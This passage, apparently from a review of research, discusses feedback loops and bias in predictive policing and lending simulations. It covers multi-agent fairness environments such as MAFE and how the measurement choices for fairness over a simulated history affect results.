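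Lum and Isaac then had the algorithm choose places to target on each day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups. This run used the existing police records, so the disparity did not come from feedback. In a second run, they assumed officers would find 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the records. The algorithm then predicted an ever larger share of crime in the places it was already targeting.

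PredPol's chief executive objected that its software used reports of crimes such as break-ins and robberies, not drug arrests. The study was also hypothetical, since Oakland's police did not use PredPol at the time, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016). Lum, who did the research with Isaac at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, responded in the group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the records included drug incidents that did not lead to an arrest. The two had chosen drug crime because they could compare the police records with a health survey. This explains why they used drug records, but it does not show that burglary records are equally distorted.

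Another objection was that the estimates place drug use where users live, which may not be where they take drugs. Lum replied that about 65 per cent of the incidents were for possession rather than dealing, and that most drug use happens indoors. But police can see drug use on a street more easily than in a house. Even if patrols were spread evenly, some of the concentration in the records could therefore come from where drug use is visible.

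The study shows that the records and the survey give very different pictures of drug crime. It could not measure how much extra crime officers find when an algorithm sends them somewhere, because the 20 per cent was an assumption. It also did not compare the algorithm with ordinary policing. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for Baltimore in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*. Across 300 simulated days, predictive policing was more accurate and on average less biased than the older practice of patrolling places with many past crimes, but its bias grew faster. Both methods produced feedback loops, and in some cases they sent too many officers to white neighbourhoods. But the Baltimore study treats recorded crime as if it were all crime, so it cannot detect bias that was already in the records.

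### Victims' reports in Bogotá

PredPol's defence assumes that victims' reports are a sounder basis for predictions than arrests. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) tested this with a simulation of Bogotá, Colombia. The city's chamber of commerce regularly surveys about 10,000 residents on whether they have been victims of a crime and whether they reported it. Depending on the district, 5 to 18 per cent of residents had been victims in the first half of 2014, and 13 to 33 per cent of those victims had gone to the police.

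Two districts show how such differences distort the records. The table applies the survey's rates to each district's population:

| | Usaquén | Kennedy |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 501,999 | 1,088,443 |
| Victims in six months | 18% | 13% |
| Victims who report | 13% | 28% |
| Estimated victims | 90,360 | 141,498 |
| Estimated reports | 11,747 | 39,619 |

Kennedy has 1.6 times as many victims as Usaquén but 3.4 times as many reports.

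The simulator first generates crimes that cluster in space and time, then removes some at random until each district matches its victimisation rate from survey data. The remaining crimes are the simulation's true crimes. The simulator then removes more, according to each district's reporting rate, to produce the police records. Akpinar and colleagues trained a model similar to PredPol's on about four years of these records and used it to select, on each of 189 days, the 50 one-square-kilometre cells with the most predicted crime. They repeated this in 50 simulated histories.

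A model trained on all crimes chose about the right number of squares in every district. The model trained on reports chose 20 per cent of the correct number in Usaquén and 126 per cent in Kennedy. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15 per cent of victims report, needed 2.7 times as much true crime as one in Kennedy before this model selected it. A simple moving average of past reports gave similar results, so the problem does not depend on PredPol's type of model. The problem arises even though the simulated police never make an arrest or influence the records.

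Dividing each prediction by the district's reporting rate brought the number of selected squares in most districts closer to the truth, but often selected the wrong squares within them. Suppose two squares in Usaquén each have ten crimes, and the reporting rate is 13 per cent. By chance, one might have three reports and the other none. Dividing by 0.13 turns these into estimates of 23 crimes and zero. A better correction would need reporting rates for every square, which would require separate surveys of hundreds of small areas.

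Even the district rates are uncertain. If the survey interviewed equal numbers in all 19 districts, it would have reached about 526 people in each. In Suba, 5 per cent had been victims, so the reporting rate of 19 per cent would come from about 26 people and have a standard error of 8 percentage points. The survey also records where victims live, but the simulator applies their answers to crimes committed in that district.

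These results don't show that predictive policing in Bogotá would favour the rich or the poor. Usaquén, which got too few patrols in the simulation, is among the wealthiest districts, and Kennedy, which got too many, is mostly working and lower class. The simulation also keeps crime and reporting rates fixed, although patrols might deter crime or change people's willingness to report it. If patrols deter crime, reports fall where they succeed, and the model may then send officers elsewhere.

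### A trial in Los Angeles

Three divisions of the Los Angeles police ran an experiment with real patrols between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 small areas to patrol, chosen by either an algorithm or a human analyst. The maps were assigned at random, and officers were not told which kind they had. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, found no significant difference in the racial make-up of those arrested between algorithm days and analyst days. Police made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's areas as in the analysts', but more crime occurred there too. Arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower under the algorithm in the third.

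This is evidence against the claim that switching from analysts to an algorithm immediately makes arrests more biased. It does not show that either method is fair, since both could send officers to the same over-policed places, and Brantingham and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the arrests themselves were biased. The trial was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop, because the two methods alternated within the same divisions, so crimes recorded while one was in use could influence where the other later sent officers.

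A simulator can test the methods separately by running the same city twice from the same starting records. To reproduce the effect of patrols in Los Angeles, though, it would need estimates of how many extra crimes a patrol discovers and how many it prevents. Lum and Isaac assumed a figure for the number discovered, and neither their study nor the one in Bogotá included the number prevented.

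## Training several decision-makers in one environment

The lending and policing algorithms in the previous section each control one decision-maker. A simulator with several needs a precise account of what each one sees, decides and is trying to achieve. The usual framework is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the present decisions, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters, such as the flag in MAFE's loan environment for borrowers in danger of default. "Partially observable" means that no decision-maker sees the whole state, and "decentralised" means that each one acts on its own observation. In the standard version, all the decision-makers share one reward, a number that the program returns after every step.

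### The parts of MAFE's definition

Lazri and colleagues define a multi-agent fair environment as a list of eight items:

(N, S, {Aₙ}, {Oₙ}, T, γ, {cₙ⁽ᴿ⁾}, {cₙ⁽ᶠ⁾}).

| Item | Meaning | In the loan environment |
|---|---|---|
| N | The decision-makers | Admissions, disbursement and debt management |
| S | The possible states | Everyone's finances and stage in the loan process |
| Aₙ | The decisions open to decision-maker n | A threshold, a set of queue scores or a change to instalments |
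| Oₙ | What decision-maker n can observe | The attributes of people at its stage |
| T | The transition rule | The rules for payment, default and credit scores |
| γ | The discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less | Absent from the formula for an episode's score |
| cₙ⁽ᴿ⁾ | The reward components | Profit, and counts of applications, approvals, ended loans and defaults |
| cₙ⁽ᶠ⁾ | The fairness components | The same counts for each group, and waiting times |

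MAFE adds the last two items to the standard framework. The environment returns raw counts instead of a finished reward, and the user decides how to combine them. In the published experiments, an episode's score is a weighted sum of rewards and disparities. The loan environment has three rewards (profit, the approval rate and a low default rate) and three disparities between the groups (in approvals, waiting times and defaults).

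The three decision-makers handle successive stages of a loan:

| Decision-maker | Sees | Decides |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | The people who apply at this step | The lowest qualification score the bank accepts, from 0 to 1 |
| Disbursement | Approved borrowers waiting for their money | A score from 0 to 1 for each person, which sets their place in the queue |
| Debt management | Borrowers who are repaying | A percentage change to instalments |

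The admissions and debt management decision-makers can each choose one value for everyone or one for each group. The bank can pay out only a fixed number of loans per step, so a low admissions threshold lengthens the queue of approved applicants, although the admissions decision-maker doesn't observe it. Everyone who leaves the queue becomes a borrower, and debt management can adjust their instalments.

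MAFE also lets a single model act for all three decision-makers, taking in all their observations and returning all their decisions.

### People in no particular order

Each observation is a table with one row per person, and MAFE requires that the order of the rows make no difference. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla are waiting for their money, and the disbursement policy scores them 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5. If the table lists them in reverse, the scores must be 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, so Ana still gets her money first. Mathematicians call this property permutation equivariance. An admissions threshold is a single number for many people, so reordering the table should leave it unchanged.

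An ordinary neural network can violate this requirement because it may give the first row more weight than the tenth. If the source file listed one group first, the bank could then favour that group, and the simulator would show a disparity caused by row order rather than by anyone's finances. Scoring every row with the same formula and basing any threshold on averages over the rows avoids this problem. It also works when the number of people changes from step to step.

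### Keeping the best episodes

Lazri and colleagues train their decision-makers with F-MACEM, the Fair Multi-Agent Cross-Entropy Method. Each policy is a small neural network with two layers, and its parameters are the numbers that determine its decisions. The algorithm searches for good parameters in five steps:

1. Draw 100 sets of parameters at random from a probability distribution.
2. Run one whole episode with each set.
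3. Give each episode a single score.
4. Keep the 20 sets with the highest scores.
5. Move the distribution towards those 20 and start again.

Lazri and colleagues repeat this 40 times. In the loan environment, an episode lasts up to 400 steps, so training can take 1.6 million steps. At their measured average of 0.13 seconds per step, that is about 58 hours, which fits the two to three days they report.

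Suppose the only parameter is an approval threshold and the first ten draws are centred on 0.5. If the best two are 0.3 and 0.4, the usual form of the method would centre the next draws on 0.35 and place them much closer together. This narrowing makes the search efficient, but it can discard good policies. If 0.8 was the best threshold but did badly in its one episode because many borrowers happened to default, later rounds would be unlikely to try it again.

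The single score also doesn't show how much each policy contributed. If the program pairs a good debt-management policy with a terrible admissions policy, the pair will probably miss the top 20, and the program will discard both.

### What learning together adds

In the test described in the first section, the three loan decision-makers scored higher when they all learned together than when only one learned or all followed fixed rules. To set the fixed rules, Lazri and colleagues first searched for the best admissions threshold and instalment adjustment for everyone, then for the best differences between the groups. The resulting rules had a threshold of zero for both groups, which approves every applicant, and an adjustment of 12 per cent for the advantaged group and 18 per cent for the disadvantaged group.

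This baseline left limited room for improvement. Approving everyone gives the highest possible approval rate and removes any disparity in approvals. The random queue gives both groups the same average wait. The fixed rules were therefore at or near the maximum on three of the score's six terms, so the gain from learning must have come mainly from profit and defaults. Lazri and colleagues plot the scores but do not say how many times they trained each version, so the gain could partly reflect chance.

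The test also doesn't show that separate decision-makers are useful, because it varies only how many of the bank's decisions can adapt. A single learner that saw all three tables and made all three decisions could copy anything three separate learners do, so when everyone has the same goal, it could in principle do at least as well. MAFE allows a comparison between one learner and three, which would show whether dividing the bank into departments helps or hinders training.

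### Rewards that add up and rewards that don't

In a version revised in February 2026, Lazri and colleagues also compared F-MACEM with F-MAPPO and F-MADDPG, their fairness-aware versions of two standard multi-agent learning algorithms. Both make small changes to a policy in the direction that seems to raise the reward, and both explore by adding random noise to individual decisions. F-MACEM instead tries out each policy for an entire episode. In the full loan environment, F-MACEM did significantly better than the other two on a score that gave half its weight to profit and divided the rest equally among the disparities.

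One likely reason is that F-MAPPO and F-MADDPG need a reward at every step and maximise the total. This works for profit, which adds up across steps, but not for rates. Suppose the bank approves one of two applicants from a group at one step and 90 of 100 at the next. The average of the two rates is 70 per cent, but the overall rate is 91 out of 102, or 89 per cent. Approving the other applicant at the first step would raise the average by 25 points and the overall rate by only one. An algorithm that maximises the step-by-step rates could therefore concentrate on decisions that barely affect the rate over the whole episode.

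F-MACEM avoids this problem because it needs only one score at the end. A researcher could give the other two algorithms the same score by giving the entire reward at the last step, but the algorithms would then have to determine which of up to 400 rounds of decisions led to it. Loans already involve a similar delay, since the bank may learn only dozens of steps later that it approved someone who would default.

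To find the source of the difficulty, Lazri and colleagues built a simplified loan environment in which all three algorithms improved steadily. They conclude that the two standard algorithms can handle MAFE's decisions and rewards, but fail in the full environment because of its long-term dynamics. This is plausible, but the simplified version differs in many ways, any of which could have made learning easier. It compresses each person's whole loan into a single event with one rule for the outcome, replaces the three observations with a shared one, shortens the episodes, and has fewer people with fewer attributes.

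The full comparison may also have disadvantaged F-MAPPO and F-MADDPG, which were trained on step-by-step rewards although the goal was a score for the whole episode. Lazri and colleagues cite 2024 work by Xu and others that adapted PPO, the single-learner algorithm behind F-MAPPO, to rates calculated over a whole run. Using a multi-agent version of that method would make the comparison fairer.

Training involves so much chance that researchers normally repeat it with several seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random draws. Lazri and colleagues used five seeds to test whether interventions such as free insurance have an effect, and three to study the trade-off between reward and fairness. They don't say how many they used to compare algorithms. Even with three seeds, if two algorithms were equally good, one of them would win every run a quarter of the time. Both comparisons also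 use only the loan environment. They show that F-MACEM can find good policies there, but not that it is better in general.

### Lenders that are fair one at a time

*Systemic Fairness* simulates several lenders that serve the same population but, unlike the three departments in MAFE's bank, do not work towards a shared score. Its basic version has 1,000 people, half of them in a protected group. Each person has a quality score, which is their probability of repaying, and the protected group starts with lower scores. In each of 50 periods, 100 people chosen at random apply for loans. A lender estimates their scores with some error and approves those above its threshold, which ranges from 0.5 to 0.8. Repayment raises a person's score by 0.05 and default lowers it by the same amount. The results are averages over 100 runs.

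Adding a second lender made this system fairer. The gap in true positive rates between the groups was smaller than with either lender alone, because a borrower needs only one approval and can get it from the more lenient lender. Two lenders' biases could also offset each other. When one set a higher threshold for the protected group and the other set a higher threshold for everyone else, the gap was smaller than when both were stricter with the protected group.

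The system became less fair when the groups applied to different numbers of lenders. In a larger version with 100,000 people and 20 lenders, the gap was small when everyone applied to every lender. It widened when members of the protected group applied to only three lenders, chosen at random, while everyone else applied to all 20. Suppose every lender approves 30 per cent of the creditworthy applicants from each group, independently of the others. A creditworthy person who applies to 20 lenders then has a 99.9 per cent chance of at least one approval (1 − 0.7²⁰), while one who applies to three has a 66 per cent chance (1 − 0.7³). The system therefore has a gap of 34 points even though every lender satisfies equal opportunity.

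The simulated lenders are not quite as fair as those in this example. They use the same threshold for both groups, but the protected group has lower scores, so true positive rates differ between the groups. The lenders' decisions are also not independent, since they all estimate the same underlying score. Still, *Systemic Fairness* proposes remedies that no lender could achieve by adjusting its own algorithm. The gap narrowed when the protected group chose its three lenders from the more lenient half, and the paper suggests that regulators remove penalties for applying, such as the damage each credit check does to a borrower's score.

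Gradwohl, Shapira and Tenneholtz (2025), in *Fairness under Competition*, show that a gap can arise even when everyone applies to the same lenders. Suppose two lenders each wrongly refuse 20 per cent of creditworthy applicants in both groups. For group A, each has its own model, and the two models make independent mistakes, so only 4 per cent of creditworthy applicants are unlucky twice. Neither lender has enough data on group B, so both buy the same model from an outside company. That model makes the same mistakes for both lenders, and 20 per cent of creditworthy applicants in group B get no loan at all. In general, if each lender wrongly refuses a share b, the gap is

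b(1 − b),

or 16 percentage points here. It would disappear if the lenders also used the outside model for group A, but only because more people in group A would then be refused everywhere. The gap also depends on the assumption that a second offer is worth nothing. If two offers are worth twice as much as one, the groups come out equal, because both receive the same total number of offers.

Making each lender fairer can therefore make the system less fair. To see how often this happens, Gradwohl and colleagues trained pairs of simple models on LendingClub data and applied a standard fairness correction to each. The public data don't include race or sex, so the researchers compared borrowers who had a mortgage with those who did not. They ran each experiment 500 times for each size of training set.

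| Difference between the two lenders | System less fair after correction, 300 training examples | System less fair after correction, 100,000 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | 75–82% of runs | 30.0% of runs |
| Training data | 76–83% of runs | 15.6% of runs |
| Both | 74–81% of runs | 17.4% of runs |

So with large training sets, the correction did not usually backfire. These percentages also don't measure the size of the harm. In one of the paper's runs, the correction raised the gap across the system from 0.02 to 0.44 percentage points, which would matter little to borrowers.

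Shared models are common in hiring. Bommasani and Bana (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed 4 million job applications from 3 million people that one company's algorithms had screened for various employers. Of the people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4 per cent from all ten, more than would be expected by chance. About 26 per cent of applications from Black applicants and 15 per cent of those from Asian applicants went to positions where the screening disadvantaged their group under US employment standards.

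Researchers dispute whether shared algorithms are harmful in themselves. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that they make it more likely that some people will be rejected by every decision-maker, and gives more weight to the objection that relying on one algorithm wastes information. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) concludes that more agreement between decision-makers makes the overall outcome more efficient, but that inequality can grow if they agree more about one group than about another. This matches the lending example, where the gap came from sharing a model for group B only. A simulator that gives every lender independent errors would not reproduce that gap.

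### When goals conflict

None of these lenders learns from what its rivals do. The decision-makers in MAFE do learn, but all the published experiments give them the same goal. In the health environment, the insurer learned to charge premiums close to the $1,000 limit, while the central planner spent part of its budget on subsidies that kept insurance affordable. This looks like successful cooperation because the shared score includes the insurer's profit but not the cost of the subsidies. A real government might object that public money was paying for the insurer's high prices.

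Lazri and colleagues argue that the insurer's interests overlap with everyone else's, because it profits when people are insured and healthy. That is true up to a point, but a shared goal can also produce cooperation that separate institutions would not choose. Suppose two banks can each run a campaign to attract creditworthy customers from an under-represented group. A campaign costs the bank that runs it $3 million and brings each bank new business worth $2 million. The table shows the gain to each bank in millions of dollars, with bank 1 first:

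| | Bank 2 runs a campaign | Bank 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Bank 1 runs a campaign** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Bank 1 does not** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the two banks maximise their combined gain, both run campaigns. If each maximises its own gain, neither does, because a bank always saves $1 million by leaving the campaign to its rival. A cooperative simulator would therefore predict that the group gains access to credit, while a competitive one would predict that nothing changes.

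When decision-makers have separate rewards, researchers call the model a Markov game. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) explains that such a game has no single best policy, because each participant's best policy depends on what the others do. Researchers instead look for an equilibrium, a set of policies in which no participant can gain by changing only its own. In the example, the only equilibrium is for neither bank to run a campaign. More complicated games can have several equilibria, and the disparity between groups may differ between them.

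F-MACEM would need changes to work in this setting. It ranks episodes by a single score, but an episode that scores well for the insurer may score badly for the hospital. The program could keep a separate list of the top 20 episodes for each decision-maker, but a policy that did well against this round's opponents may fail once they adapt to it. Testing a fairness rule would require retraining every decision-maker after introducing the rule, since rivals might take advantage of a bank that follows it.

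MAFE's software already returns separate components for each decision-maker, so users can give them different goals. Much recent work still uses a shared goal. For example, *AdaFair-MARL* (2025) adds a fairness constraint to a fully cooperative game. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) studies conflicts between self-interest and the common good, and criticises popular training methods for rewarding fair behaviour at each moment while neglecting fairness over the whole game. However, it addresses fairness among the decision-makers rather than fairness to the people they make decisions about, so two rival banks could meet its standard by earning equal profits even if both refused loans to the same group.

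Other simulators model realistic conflicts but have different aims. In *Dynamic Reinsurance Treaty Bidding via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), competitors bid to take over part of an insurer's risk, and each learns to maximise its own mix of profit, protection against extreme losses and efficiency. The reward does not include how policyholders fare. Zhang and colleagues also used their SOCIOVERSE2 framework, which includes the Chicago study, to simulate drug purchasing by a government, a medical institution and competing drug firms, each with its own objective. They compared the simulated winners with the historical ones in 325 markets, but ran the simulation only once.

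The hospital simulator in *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (2026) comes closer to modelling the conflicts missing from MAFE's health environment. An administrator first sets bonuses, capacity and the intensity of audits. Care teams then decide which patients to accept, postpone or refuse and how much effort to put in, and coding staff can record a patient's condition as more complex than it is. In MAFE, a sick person joins the queue and gets a bed as soon as the hospital's ranking and capacity allow. If care teams in MAFE could refuse expensive patients, the poorest region might still have the fewest people treated even if the queue ranked every region fairly.

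## Measuring fairness over a simulated history

A simulation can produce hundreds of rounds of decisions, which a researcher has to reduce to a few numbers before comparing policies. The order of the calculations can determine whether a policy looks fair. Suppose a bank receives applications from two groups and approves 80 per cent of each group's applications in one period, then 20 per cent in the next, when money is tighter. Each group sends 100 applications in all, but group A sends 90 in the first period and group B only 10. Calculating each period's approval rate and then averaging the two gives 50 per cent for both groups, while pooling the applications first gives 74 per cent for group A and 26 per cent for group B.

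| | Group A applies | Group A approved | Group B applies | Group B approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period one (80%) | 90 | 72 | 10 | 8 |
| Period two (20%) | 10 | 2 | 90 | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 74 | 100 | 26 |

The gap in approval rates is zero in each period, so the average gap is also zero, and the bank appears to satisfy demographic parity. If the researcher instead pools the applications from all periods before calculating the rates, the bank has approved 74 per cent of those from group A and 26 per cent of those from group B, a gap of 48 points. D'Amour and colleagues found the same paradox with true positive rates, and *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) describes such failures of round-by-round fairness as a central finding of the field.

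The totals show that group B got much less credit, but not why. Its members may have applied late by chance, or because the bank opened branches in their area only in the second period. Totals can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose each group sends 50 applications per period, and the bank approves 80 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B in the first period, then swaps the rates in the second. Both groups end with an overall approval rate of 50 per cent, despite a 60-point gap in each period.

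### Dividing before or after adding

Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making*, argue for adding up approvals and applicants over all steps before comparing groups, because training a policy on the gap at each step can reward unequal treatment over time. In their example, a bank refuses everyone at one step, when one blue applicant and 100 red ones apply, and approves everyone at the next, when 100 blue applicants and one red one apply. The gap in approval rates is zero at both steps, but over the two steps the bank approves 100 of 101 blue applicants and only one of 101 red ones.

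Suppose the bank will approve only one red applicant in total. The second step has only one red applicant, so approving that person makes the red approval rate there 100 per cent, the same as the blue rate. Approving someone at the first step instead would raise the red rate there by one point and leave a gap of 100 points at the second. The bank would therefore favour people who apply when few others in their group do, even though the red group gets one loan either way.

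Xu and colleagues instead propose a long-term benefit rate, which divides everything a group received over the run by everything it needed. For equal opportunity, this is the true positive rate over the whole run. With several groups, the disparity is the highest rate minus the lowest. In a lending simulation, a policy trained to reduce this disparity ended with a disparity of 2 points, 87.5 per cent smaller than under a policy that optimised only for profit.

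Such a ratio can stay the same while the need grows. In a simulated epidemic, Xu and colleagues divide the vaccinations each group receives by its new infections. A group with 100 infections and 10 vaccinations has the same ratio as one with 10 infections and 1 vaccination. They acknowledge this problem and suggest adding a separate term to the objective to limit the need itself.

### What MAFE counts

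Lazri and colleagues designed MAFE to return raw counts so that users can sum them over an episode before calculating a rate. At each step, the health environment returns the deaths and population in every region. A user can calculate a mortality rate for each step and average the rates, or divide total deaths by total population, both summed over the episode. The second method would be impossible if the software returned only rates. Lazri and colleagues generally prefer this method because a single unusual step affects the result less.

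For two groups, MAFE's measure of disparity in loan approvals is

−|approvals for A / applications from A − approvals for B / applications from B|,

where each count is a total for the episode. The minus sign turns the gap into a penalty, so the best possible value is zero. In the example at the start of this section, the measure would be −0.48. The general formula also allows later steps to count for less, but the loan environment's own formulas weight all steps equally.

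The user still has to choose what to divide by. Lazri and colleagues first describe mortality as deaths divided by population, but their detailed specification divides deaths by the number of illnesses that ended. Suppose two regions have 1,000 people each. In the first, 200 people fall ill and 20 die, and in the second, 100 fall ill and 10 die. Mortality per person is twice as high in the first region, but mortality per illness is 10 per cent in both. A central planner judged by mortality per illness would get no credit for preventing illness in the first region.

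The measure of waiting times has a similar gap, because it averages only over borrowers who have received their money. If the bank approves 100 people in group B, pays ten of them after one step and never pays the rest, the group's average wait is one step. The raw counts show the problem, with 100 approvals and only ten payments. But they don't show how loans are spread within a group, because ten loans to one person count the same as one loan to each of ten people.

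### More than two groups

For the four regions in the health environment, MAFE uses the standard deviation of the regional rates:

−√[((r₁ − m)² + (r₂ − m)² + (r₃ − m)² + (r₄ − m)²)/4],

where r₁ to r₄ are the rates and m is their average. This single number depends on every region, but very different situations can produce the same value:

| Mortality in the four regions | Standard deviation | Highest minus lowest | Worst region |
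|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 5%, 5%, 9% | 1.7 points | 4 points | 9% |
| 3%, 7%, 7%, 7% | 1.7 points | 4 points | 7% |
| 5%, 5%, 9%, 9% | 2.0 points | 4 points | 9% |
| 9%, 9%, 9%, 9% | 0 | 0 | 9% |

The first two rows have the same average and standard deviation, but one has a single region far behind the rest and the other has a single region far ahead. The standard deviation also gives small regions as much weight as large ones. Subtracting the lowest rate from the highest, as Xu and colleagues do, ignores the regions in between, so it gives the first and third rows the same value. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of bias in speech software, also distinguishes measures of the worst pair from measures of the overall spread.

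The last row is perfectly fair by either measure, although no region is better off than in the first row and three are worse off. *M²FGB* (2025) criticises the assumption that closer rates are necessarily better and instead minimises the harm to the worst-off group. The second row would score best on that measure and the other three would score the same, so the score would not reflect the extra deaths in the last row.

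Small groups can dominate a measure based on extremes. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports a model whose gap in error rates on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, was 1.0, the largest possible value. Excluding groups with fewer than 30 test records, which together held only eight of the 1,235, reduced the gap to 0.296.

### Equal approval rates or equal wealth

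In *Simulating Eutopia*, Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) built a lending simulator, Eutopia, to compare lenders that aim for equality in decisions, such as approval rates, with lenders that aim for equality in outcomes, such as borrowers' later wealth. The simulator has 12,000 men, 12,000 women and one lender.

At each step, some people apply and the lender approves or refuses them. A repaid loan earns the lender 18 per cent interest and adds 17 per cent of the loan to the borrower's wealth. If the borrower defaults, the lender loses the whole loan and the borrower's wealth stays the same. Each approval also briefly raises the application rate of the borrower's group, and the richer group applies more often. If one group is 10 per cent richer than the average of the two and the other is 10 per cent poorer, the richer group's basic application rate is 1.5 times the poorer group's. A refusal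 has no direct effect, but a group that the lender often refuses gets fewer of these boosts and falls behind in wealth, so its members apply less often.

The people in the simulation come from Adult, an extract of 1994 census data. Adult has no loan data, so Palit and colleagues invent the loan sizes and default risks. They convert each person's estimated chance of earning over $50,000 into a starting wealth between $10,000 and $200,000, which makes men about $13,000 richer than women on average.

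The lender maximises profit plus a fairness term, which depends on the true positive rates of men and women under equality of opportunity, and on their average wealth under equality of outcome. Both fairness terms have three versions, which reduce the gap between the groups, raise the lower of the two figures, or raise their sum. The weight on the fairness term normally rises while the lender misses a set target and falls once it meets the target. For the wealth gap, Palit and colleagues also tried a fixed weight.

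Each lender operated for 3,000 rounds of 200 steps, with wealth carried over from round to round. The table gives averages over ten runs for lenders that pursued only profit or tried to reduce a gap:

| Lender's aim | Profit, as share of maximum | Final wealth gap | Never received a loan (men, women) | Loans per person (men, women) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 100% | $1.18 million | Not reported | Not reported |
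| Equal true positive rates | 99% | $1.09 million | 24%, 21% | 318, 80 |
| Equal wealth, adjustable weight | 17% | $72,000 | 0%, 0% | 243, 227 |
| Equal wealth, fixed weight | 65% | $47,000 | 1%, 1% | 174, 161 |

The lender that aimed for equal true positive rates approved 65 per cent of applications from each sex, but men submitted about four times as many. It met its target early, and the weight on fairness fell almost to zero within 40 rounds. After that, the lender behaved much like the profit-only lender. The share of women who received a loan in a given round eventually fell to 2 per cent, while the share of men rose to 12 per cent. Across all three versions of equality of opportunity, 15 to 26 per cent of each group never received a loan.

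The lenders that aimed for equal wealth had to keep correcting the gap because it reopened repeatedly. The lender with a fixed weight earned about two thirds of the maximum profit. It earned more than the lender with an adjustable weight because it approved 58 or 59 per cent of applications rather than about three quarters, and fewer of its borrowers defaulted. Measuring wealth was not enough to make the groups equal. When the aim was to raise the poorer group's wealth or total wealth, women overtook men and ended $3.1 million and $2.0 million ahead, respectively, because neither aim penalises a gap.

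Equalising wealth can also require different approval rates for men and women. With the adjustable weight, the running gap in approval rates went from 35 points in women's favour to 12 points in men's before ending near one point. The small final gap would not compensate men who were refused in the early rounds.

One of Palit and colleagues' own comparisons suggests that long-term equity does not require a learning algorithm that, like the one behind these results, anticipates how its policy will change who applies. Soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm without this foresight, earned 70 per cent of the maximum profit with a wealth gap of only $8,000 when it aimed for equal wealth. Palit and colleagues nevertheless conclude that such foresight is necessary.

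The averages also make some of the gaps look smaller than they were. With the adjustable weight, men finished ahead in some runs and women in others, so the differences partly cancelled out. The $72,000 in the table is the gap between the two groups' average wealth across all runs. The gap within each run averaged $252,000, regardless of which group was ahead.

### Results that follow from the assumptions

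Several of these findings depend on how Palit and colleagues set the default risks. They rank people by starting wealth within each sex and assign risks from 25 per cent for the poorest to 5 per cent for the richest. These risks never change. A loan is profitable on average if the default risk d satisfies

0.18(1 − d) > d,

or d below about 15.3 per cent, which is true of 51 per cent of men and 51 per cent of women. A lender that cares only about profit therefore has reason to approve similar shares of both sexes. This helps explain why equality of opportunity cost it almost nothing and changed so little. If women's risks had been higher than men's, the criterion would have demanded more of the lender.

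The fixed risks also help explain why so many people never got a loan. Someone in the riskier half stays there through all 3,000 rounds, even if a few loans would have made them richer than people the lender considers safe. If wealth reduced the risk of default, a lender planning far ahead might treat a first loan to a poor applicant as an investment, and fewer people might be permanently excluded.

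The assumption that default costs borrowers nothing also favours the lenders that approve more people, because it means that every loan raises borrowers' expected wealth. In the model of Liu and colleagues, by contrast, lending to people who are likely to default lowers their average credit score. Eutopia's riskiest borrowers gain 17 per cent of the loan three times out of four. If default cost them more than 51 per cent of the loan, borrowing would make them poorer on average.

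The growing wealth gap comes largely from the rule that richer groups apply more. Even when the lender approves everyone, the final gap is $3.26 million. For the lender with the adjustable weight, the average gap fell from $252,000 to $96,000 when Palit and colleagues halved both the boost from an approval and the gain from a repaid loan. Doubling both raised it to $1.2 million, though the results varied widely between runs. Eutopia shows that inequality can grow despite equal approval rates when applications depend on wealth. How fast this would happen at a real bank depends on how strongly applications respond to wealth there, which cannot be determined from the census data.

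### Who sets the groups, weights and horizon

In both simulators, whoever sets up the experiment makes these choices. Lazri and colleagues compare regions in the health environment partly because Black families are more likely to live where health care is scarce. But mortality can be equal across regions and still differ by race. If every region is three quarters white and one quarter Black, with mortality of 8 per cent among white people and 16 per cent among Black people, overall mortality is 10 per cent in every region. MAFE's measure would then show no disparity. The survey behind the environment records race, so a user could count deaths by race instead.

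Users also set the weights. To find out what fairness costs, Lazri and colleagues trained policies on

λ × average reward − (1 − λ) × average disparity,

for values of λ spread evenly between 0 and 1, then plotted the reward and fairness of each. Every point is the average of three training runs. They found "only a subtle trade-off" in all three environments. Rewards fell most when the weight on fairness was much larger than the weight on reward, and a little weight on fairness sometimes even raised rewards, which they attribute to the search avoiding poor solutions.

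The trade-off in lending is mild partly because the chosen rewards include the approval rate as well as profit. They therefore already favour approving everyone, which also removes one of the disparities. If the reward had been profit alone, the trade-off might have been steeper. The curves also show only the policies that F-MACEM found, and a better algorithm could find policies that are both fairer and more profitable.

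Even equal weights involve a judgement about how much fairness is worth. Lazri and colleagues divide profit by 89,000 to put it on the same scale as the rates. With λ at one half and three terms on each side, reducing the disparity in approvals by one percentage point is worth as much as $890 of profit over the episode. Dividing by 178,000 would double that to $1,780, and the bank might learn a different policy.

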